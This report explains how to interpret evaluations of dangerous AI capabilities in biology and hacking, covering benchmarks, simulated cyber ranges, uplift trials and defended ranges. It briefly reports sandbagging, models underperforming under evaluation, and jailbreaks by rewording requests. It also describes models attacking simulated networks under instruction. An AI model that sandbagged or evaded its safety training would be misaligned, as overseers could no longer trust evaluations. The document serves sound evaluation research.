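# Sandbox Success and Real-World Completion in Claims About Dangerous AI Capabilities

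## What separates a test result from real-world harm

Companies that build advanced AI models, and government institutes that test them, publish evidence on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or carry out long projects without supervision. Companies and governments rely partly on this evidence in deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The studies vary widely. Some ask a model questions. Others let it attempt a whole operation in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from real systems. Trials compare people who have the model with people who don't, and a few reports describe what a model did to a system that was not built as a test.

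A result from April 2026 shows how easily these run together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a set of capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), hacking puzzles that a player solves by breaking into a prepared system and retrieving a hidden string. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Someone passing the news on might put it in any of these ways:

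- Mythos Preview succeeds at expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time.
- Mythos Preview can attack a company network from first entry to full takeover.
- Mythos Preview enables people with little training to carry out attacks that were beyond them.
- Mythos Preview can break into the networks of real companies.

The 73% supports only the statement about puzzles. AISI says even expert-level CTFs "only test specific skills in isolation". It tested network takeover in a separate simulation, which the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The Decoder covered the April tests in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, under the sub-heading "Anthropic's Claude Mythos can autonomously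 hack corporate networks". The article's text gives the caveats, but the sub-heading omits both the weak defences and the fact that the network was a simulation. This is a mild case of a merged claim, which presents one kind of result as if it were another.

### Four kinds of result

A single-task result is success on one isolated question or exercise, such as a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge or a written question about a failed virology experiment. Someone has chosen the problem in advance and knows it has an answer. Leading models now outscore virologists on such virology questions, but Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) caution in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that these scores do not establish an ability to carry out an experiment from start to finish.

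A full-chain result means that an agent completed every step of an operation in a simulated environment. For hacking, this environment is usually a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. Unlike a single puzzle, a full chain requires the agent to remember what it has found, choose what to do next, and notice when something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and could not recover from simple errors.

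Uplift is the difference in success at a task between people who have the AI and similar people who don't. It depends partly on the users, who must know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one.

Real-world completion is success against a live system, or in a physical laboratory, that was not built to test the AI. It may involve defenders watching the network, materials that someone has to obtain, and targets whose weaknesses nobody arranged beforehand.

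The later of these results do not necessarily imply the earlier ones. An agent may break into a live system by itself without making any person more capable. A model that never finishes a simulated operation may still help a person with the one step they could not do alone. A neglected live server can also be an easier target than a well-designed cyber range.

When a person asks for an attack and the agent does all the work, the line between helping a person and acting alone is unclear. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the AI-alone result, nobody can tell whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico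 Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the models' own scores would have overstated what those novices achieved with them.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose 2% of people complete a difficult task with the internet alone, and 4% complete it when they also have an AI model. It is correct to say either that the AI doubled the success rate or that it raised the rate by two percentage points, but the two descriptions leave very different impressions. A rise from 40% to 80% is also a doubling, but it means forty more successes in every hundred people instead of two.

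Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* is a guideline for reporting randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to have a treatment or not, so that the groups differ only in that. For yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends reporting both the ratio and the difference, because clinicians and lay readers tend to overestimate an effect presented only as a ratio. A related guideline, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, warns of overstatement particularly when the outcome is rare. However, the ratio tends to vary less across populations with different baselines, so it applies better to people outside the trial.

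A small difference in success rates can still pose a large risk if many people try. Two extra successes per hundred people would mean 200 more capable people if 10,000 were trying, and probably none if five were. A trial can estimate the difference but not the number of people who would try.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as U = HAI / H, the performance of humans with AI divided by that of humans alone. When nobody succeeds without the AI, H is zero and U becomes infinite. They treat an infinite U as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But zero successes in a small group do not establish zero ability. If the true success rate without AI is 2%, a comparison group of 20 people will have no successes about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and a single success in the AI group would then raise the flag.

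A comparison group that works without AI is hard to set up. The group usually has ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in. People in the group may therefore get some help from AI, which would tend to make the measured uplift too small.

Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses the word for help to bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for weapons risks without a methodological definition, and OpenAI has applied it to the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The vagueness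 matters most when uplift defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company set its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a number.

### Threat models

What counts as material depends on the threat model, which states who would cause harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. Changing only the actor can change the answer. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain mainly information and troubleshooting but remain short of practical skill. An organised group can divide the work and use the same information to carry out an operation. States may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest gain could still matter a great deal when added to specialist staff and good laboratories.

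The steps matter because most operations have a bottleneck, the step at which most attempts fail, and help with other steps changes little. In biology, much of the disagreement is about where the bottleneck lies. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts see major obstacles in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and executing complex procedures. If they are right, a model that answers written questions well helps with a step that was not stopping many people. A trial in a physical biology laboratory gives this view some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that access to AI did not improve novices' completion of a core sequence of tasks, but so few people finished in either group that the result is weak evidence. On the other side, Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the importance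 of hands-on know-how. A study that does not specify its bottleneck cannot contribute much to this dispute, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) accordingly recommends that researchers derive their definition of uplift from an explicit risk model.

A threat model also distinguishes ability from willingness to act and from harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that completing a task in a demonstration reveals little about when a system would attempt it, how reliably it would succeed, or whether the conditions of its use would allow the feared consequences. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the results show what the model can do under instruction, but not whether it would attack unprompted or whether the version available to the public would refuse. Harm also depends on other facts, such as what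 the network contains and how quickly its owner recovers.

### The arithmetic of a ten-step chain

Suppose an operation requires ten steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each one, regardless of how the others go. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If the agent can retry each step once without consequences, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent completes all ten steps in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of attempts. The retries raise the completion rate without making the agent any better at hacking.

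Many simulations allow retries. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. On a defended network, the first failure may alert someone who shuts the agent out. If defenders catch every failure this way, the agent can't retry and the completion rate drops back to 35%. If they notice only half of the failures, the rate is about 57%.

| Success at each step | Every failure ends the attempt | Half of failures end the attempt | One free retry at every step |
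|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a task almost as often as one that succeeds at 99% when retries are free, but its completion rate is thirty percentage points lower when any failure ends the attempt. AISI expects that its own test environments without defences will soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, and it plans ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

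A sandbox can also make an agent look weaker than it would be in use. An attacker with many targets does not need a high success rate. An agent that succeeds in 35% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Testers also limit how much text a model can process. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt on its ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, argues that a claim that omits how testers prompted and equipped the model is really about a test configuration.

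An agent that rarely completes a task alone can complete it far more often with a human partner. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of nine steps in a ten-step task, but only 5% of the time at the remaining step. Alone, it completes about 2% of attempts, which looks harmless. If a human partner takes over the hardest step and succeeds at it 90% of the time, the pair completes 35%. The same arithmetic applies to a person with the agent's success rates who gets help from an AI. Making one of the nine easier steps certain raises the person's completion rate only from 1.9% to 2.2%, while raising success at the hardest step from 5% to 10% doubles it to just under 4%.

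The assumption that steps fail independently may not hold. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, its completion rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on whether the failures fall in different attempts or the same ones. An agent that fails because it lacks some knowledge is likely to fail again on a retry. A puzzle score is also an unreliable estimate of the success rate for each step. At 73% per step, an agent would finish AISI's 32-step simulation about once in 24,000 attempts, but Mythos Preview finished it three times in ten. Presumably many of the steps were easier than an expert puzzle, or the agent could try again after failing, or both.

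### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They trace the gap to three weaknesses in testing.

Many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, a model can find shortcuts to the right answer. It may also have seen the questions in its training data, which most developers neither track nor disclose. Tests can also understate a model's ability. In some experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

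Even a valid test may miss behaviour that appears only in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions.

Testers cannot check for every failure because nobody can list in advance all the ways people will use a general-purpose system. For instance, simply rewording a harmful request has sometimes gotten past a model's safety training.

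Bengio and colleagues think that, on balance, tests often overstate practical usefulness because real work is messier than a controlled exercise. They are more cautious about hacking, where they think tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. Results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. But a test may also record a failure where a human could easily have helped, and outside groups have reportedly elicited more hacking ability from some models than pre-release tests had found.

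An assessment based on evidence from before December 2025 found that AI systems could not reliably execute long, multi-stage attacks. That finding is now dated. In April 2026, AISI observed an AI system complete 32 steps in a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders, so there is still a gap between test results and real-world harm. This gap is a reason for wider uncertainty in both directions, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly adds that such uncertainty doesn't prove a dangerous capability is hidden.

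## Tests of single tasks in biology and hacking

Testers measure performance on single tasks by giving each new model the same problems and scoring its answers the same way. In both biology and hacking, the score depends heavily on how they chose the problems and on the conditions the model worked under.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety to measure whether a model can help when a virology experiment goes wrong. A typical question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the test-taker must identify the problem or the best next step.

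According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions to the test from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322. The test concentrates on methods that could serve both research and misuse, but omits a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

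In the multiple-response format, each question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a five-statement question right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming the judgements are independent.

SecureBio set the human baseline by giving each virologist only questions from their claimed areas of expertise. The virologists could use the internet, according to the summary *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

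The statement that o3 "outperformed 94% of virologists" comes from a separate comparison, in which SecureBio compared each virologist's score on their own questions with o3's score on the same questions. (The AI Frontiers commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts o3 in the 95th percentile.) The percentage counts people, so it doesn't show how large o3's lead was. If every question had five statements, the virologists' average score of 22.1% and o3's 43.8% would correspond to judging about 74% and 85% of the statements correctly, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than "94%" suggests.

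The correct answers are also just those that a few virologists agreed on. In SecureBio's interpretation, individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models have learned it from their training data. In a few cases, several models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key, and it isn't obvious that the key was right.

Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biological content filters off. It scored 52.0% and did better than every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. SecureBio issued a revised version of the test with 279 questions in July. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models on the 107 questions that need no image. The best of them, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download,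 scored 56.4%, more than twice the 21.1% scored by expert virologists. GPT-5.5 answered a different set of questions, so its score can't be compared with GLM-5.2's.

### LAB-Bench and the format of questions

LAB-Bench, first published in 2024, covers more of the everyday work of biology, including finding facts in papers, reading figures, using databases, handling DNA sequences and correcting faulty laboratory protocols. It used multiple-choice questions because they are easy to grade. Models have since come close to the maximum score or outperformed humans on several of its parts.

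*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original test with more than 1,900 harder tasks. Most require the model to write its own answer, and many require it to find the right source first. In the original test, for instance, a model received a figure and answered a question about it, but in the hardest version of the new task it must first find the paper and then the figure. Every model did worse on the new test in every category the two tests share, with drops in accuracy of 26% to 46%. The models knew as much biology as before, and the drop came from the more realistic tasks. Even the new test leaves out laboratory work, unclear goals and projects that last for weeks.

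The question format can determine whether models appear to match experts. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice protocol questions, while human experts averaged 79%. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model scored lower, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The two comparisons used different experts, but the answer options seem to have helped the models more than they helped the experts.

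### Capture-the-flag exercises

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag exercises into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Mythos Preview's 73% at the expert level is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. This average does not distinguish a model that always solves the same three-quarters of the exercises from one that can solve nearly all of them but fails on some attempts. The second model would be more useful to an attacker who can try again.

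Cybench, a public collection of 40 exercises from four hacking competitions, shows how quickly these tests become too easy. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025. The best solved 11 of the 40 exercises, even with ten attempts at each. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, solves nearly all 40.

### From a flaw to a working attack

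Most capture-the-flag exercises use small systems with planted flaws. Newer tests use flaws that researchers found in real software. They also distinguish between triggering a flaw, typically by making the program crash, and building an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid, such as running the attacker's own code.

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether a model can trigger a software flaw when given the program's source code and a description of the flaw. It includes 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The best systems that year succeeded about 20% of the time.

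*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym ends, giving models an input that already triggers the flaw and requiring them to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview completed 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 120.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divided the path from flaw to full control into 16 steps and tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws but did not reach full control on any of them in the main test. Mythos Preview triggered 37 and reached full control on 18. Counting only triggered flaws would have made the two models look fairly similar.

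| | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 | 898 | 41 |
| The model receives | Description, source code | Description, source code, triggering input | Description, source code, the developers' fix |
| Success | The flaw is triggered | The model runs its own code | Up to 16 steps, ending with the model running its own code |
| Software's protections | Not relevant to the score | Off in the main test | On |
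| Attempts counted | One | One, within two hours | Best of three, 300 turns each |

These differences make the headline numbers hard to compare. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of ExploitGym's tasks with the protections off and on 44% of ExploitBench's with the protections on. ExploitGym includes 185 flaws in V8, the software that ExploitBench also tests. Mythos Preview exploited 38 of them with protections off. When Wang and colleagues repeated those 38 with protections on, it exploited 17, or 9% of the 185, compared with 44% on ExploitBench. One reason for the gap is that Lee and Brumley chose flaws that were known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, whereas many in ExploitGym may not be. Lee and Brumley also supplied the fix, which reveals where the flaw is, and counted the best of three attempts.

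The scoring rule also affects how models compare. In ExploitGym, a model proves that it has run its own code by retrieving a hidden string. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, but Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the model had used the flaw they specified. This rule is sensible for comparing models on the same problem, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked, and the two models were nearly level when counted by strings retrieved.

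### Epoch AI's index of hacking tests

Single tests give conflicting results, so the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The evidence for a jump is good, but the size of the jump is uncertain. The index also includes some simulated networks, so it doesn't measure only single tasks, and these networks contributed to Mythos Preview's lead.

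Epoch AI gives two reasons why some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. First, some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Second, several of the first comparisons used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum. The difference became clear on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where models still had room to improve.

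Epoch AI limits its conclusion to exploiting software flaws. It found no test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. Reports of flaws rose sharply after organisations began using Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but spending on finding them rose too, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. One company claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

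An attacker needs to both find and exploit a flaw, but most of the tests supply the flaw. ExploitGym gives some indirect evidence about finding flaws, because Mythos Preview retrieved 69 strings through a flaw other than the one supplied. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later test that covers finding, triggering and repairing 920 real flaws.

### How settings change a score

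Some developers report the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance on every task would score 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The tests in Epoch AI's index allow between one and 16 attempts. Meta allows ten, arguing that real attackers have many opportunities. That is reasonable for attacks nobody notices, but a reader who compares Meta's figure with a single-attempt score will overestimate Meta's model.

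Hints can matter as much. On one set of ten practice machines, Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present and listed the intermediate steps. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer and it moved on to the next. The four models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but none took over any of the machines. By contrast, OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a test of web applications, without giving the model a description of the flaw or the source code.

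More time helps some models but not others. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes. Extra guidance can even make models perform worse. When Lee and Brumley prompted models that seemed stuck or were running out of turns, GPT-5.5 got further on many flaws, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse and Mythos Preview reached full control on 16 flaws instead of 18.

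Refusals can make a capable model look weak. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Testers therefore often work with safeguards off, meaning without some or all of the refusals and filters that ordinary users meet. Wang and colleagues did this for their main results, so the score of 120 describes what the model can do. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, which is what an ordinary user could expect from asking directly. Neither result covers a user who finds a way around the filters.

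Trivial details can also lower a score. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, so the scoring program treated clear answers as missing.

### What success and failure can show

These tests were originally most useful when models failed them. If an attack requires a certain skill and a model clearly lacks it, the model cannot carry out that attack alone. This argument holds only if the skill is necessary and the model failed because it lacked the skill, not because of a refusal, a short time limit or a formatting error. The argument is also weaker for a model that assists a person, since the person may have the missing skill. Meta used a version of it for Code World Model, an open model that solved a quarter of the Cybench exercises and scored about as well as experts on the VCT. But Meta concluded that releasing the model would add little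 risk mainly because other open models were at least as capable.

Success supports much less, because a necessary skill is rarely sufficient. AI Frontiers nevertheless claimed from the VCT scores that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", reasoning that hundreds of millions of people would now have a virologist's skills, though the test involved none of those people. SecureBio is more careful. It concedes that a user needs some expertise even to ask such detailed questions, but argues that manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where expert advice becomes necessary. That is plausible, but only a trial with beginners can test it.

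A test can lose its value as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could give dangerous help, and that a model able to do so would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If only 20% of harmless models pass, a failure lowers the estimate from 10% to below 1%, and a pass raises it to about 35%. Now suppose that harmless models improve until 90% of them pass the same test. A pass then raises the estimate only to between 10% and 11%, and about nine models in ten will pass, so the test is almost worthless.

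A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart, even if they score below 100%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, though it estimates that about 5% of the test's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, more relevant to real risks. A saturated test is therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

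Companies can no longer use failure on the easier tests as evidence that their best models are safe. Harder questions would restore some of that evidence, but Donoughe points out in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts cannot write a reliable answer key for a model that knows more than they do. Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI work until 2026, proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then checking the predictions against those results. He acknowledges that this would not work for judging new ideas or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

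## Simulated operations from start to finish

A model that solves every puzzle may still be unable to link many steps into one operation, so AISI started building cyber ranges to test this. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described how the puzzles differed from real networks. Many ran only on Linux servers, although company networks also use Windows. Every machine could usually reach every other, there were few false leads, and puzzles with good monitoring for intruders were hard to find. Someone attacking a company has to explore an unfamiliar network, follow leads that go nowhere and avoid getting caught. Ghanem said avoiding detection was probably the first ability to test, but the ranges AISI used in spring 2026 did not yet test it.

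### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

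Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average over ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Most of that lead came from the three attempts in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps. Those three account for 96 of its 220 total steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the other seven. When Mythos Preview failed, then, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average.

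Whether full completions or the average number of steps completed matters more depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to shut down the whole network needs a full completion, but a thief who wants one file may find it halfway through. A person could also take over where the model stalls. The average is useful for tracking models that never finish, though it counts easy and hard steps equally. AISI also warns that step counts can't show why a model stopped. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

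AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI drew no conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models completed the 32-step range first, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

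The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Ten attempts are too few to measure this improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. By July 2026 the range was becoming too easy to measure further progress. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average.

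### What the ranges left out

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The condition about access matters because the testers placed the model inside the network. In a real attack, getting in is a separate problem that may involve deceiving an employee or finding a flaw in an internet-facing system. AISI had also arranged the weaknesses in a chain, so a route to the end existed. An attacker on a real network doesn't know whether such a route exists, and may spend days on one that leads nowhere.

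Besides having no defenders and no penalty for raising alerts, the ranges had no defensive software that might have blocked the model.

In a large network, thousands of machines, old systems and the daily activity of staff make the right target harder to find. They can also hide an intruder, and old systems often have weaknesses that nobody has fixed. A range of 20 machines lacks these features, so it may be easier or harder than a real network.

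### Zero Energy, a range with defences

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network had stronger controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

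AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time.

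GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that success on a weakly defended range did not carry over to a stronger one. OpenAI's later models passed the same test reliably, which shows how quickly such a reassuring result can go out of date. Twelve successes in a row make a low success rate very unlikely, though they do not prove a rate of 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

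| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Company network | Industrial control system | Network of a research company |
| Planted route | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defences | No defensive software or defenders | No defensive software or defenders | Strong controls and automated protection, but no defenders |
| Full completions | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

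AISI gave the models only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, presumably refers to an unusually fast run, since the median run took about three times as long.

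AISI gives several reasons why the range was easier than a well-defended network:

- Software on the machines could block some attacks automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- A Windows feature that helps protect login details was off because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

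The last of these weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside, because they skipped a stage the designers had meant them to face. It has less effect on the finding that they took control of the internal systems.

Other differences could make a real attack harder or easier. Zero Energy had no real users and no old equipment, and it ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. Attacking a typical company would require different skills, but it may also be less carefully protected than a network that specialists designed to be secure.

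Zero Energy supports a strong full-chain claim about the models acting alone. It doesn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. Because AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, it also doesn't measure what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do.

### Ranges with active defenders

Zero Energy does not show what happens when a defender fights back. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same simulated network. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to imitate one of five known state-linked hacking groups. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived, and the two then competed for about five and a half hours.

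The attacker won all ten contests on a simulated company network, taking between 2 and 12 machines, while all ten on a simulated military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the imitated group nor the choice of defending model changed this pattern. In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took over the defender's own security software and used it against the network, so the defensive tool also gave the attacker something new to exploit.

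The attackers had only five and a half hours, so they would probably have failed to take over the military network even without an AI defender. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade range and about 4 hours to take over a company one. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have mattered, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were scanning the same systems repeatedly. Only a longer contest, run with and without a defender, could show whether the time limit or the defender stopped them.

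The twenty contests also cover just two networks, so they are weak evidence of how often defenders would succeed elsewhere. Most of the researchers, including all four lead authors, are affiliated with Alias Robotics, a company that sells security AI. The earlier work did compare networks with and without AI defenders, and the defenders cut the attackers' success by 0% to 55%.

### CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's ranges

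Researchers at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, study real incidents, work out which decisions the attackers faced and build new simulated organisations around those decisions. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes some that have simulated employees who may fall for a deception, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and meeting recordings that contain useful information. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers from their training data.

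Scores vary much more on these scenarios than on isolated tasks. Mythos 5 averaged 36.7%, while some models of the same period scored 0%. A model with hacking skills can still score 0%, because occasional failures at single steps add up over a long chain.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows the same effect in a newer model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On isolated tasks that simulate network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, so anyone looking only at those tasks would have missed most of the improvement.

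GPT-6 Astra's gains did not extend to tests of avoiding detection, where it scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. That skill matters least on ranges without defenders, so results from those ranges may exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is. Irregular also found no successful attacks against what it calls fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI used the word for a whole network, while many of Irregular's other tests involved individual products such as databases, browsers and phones.

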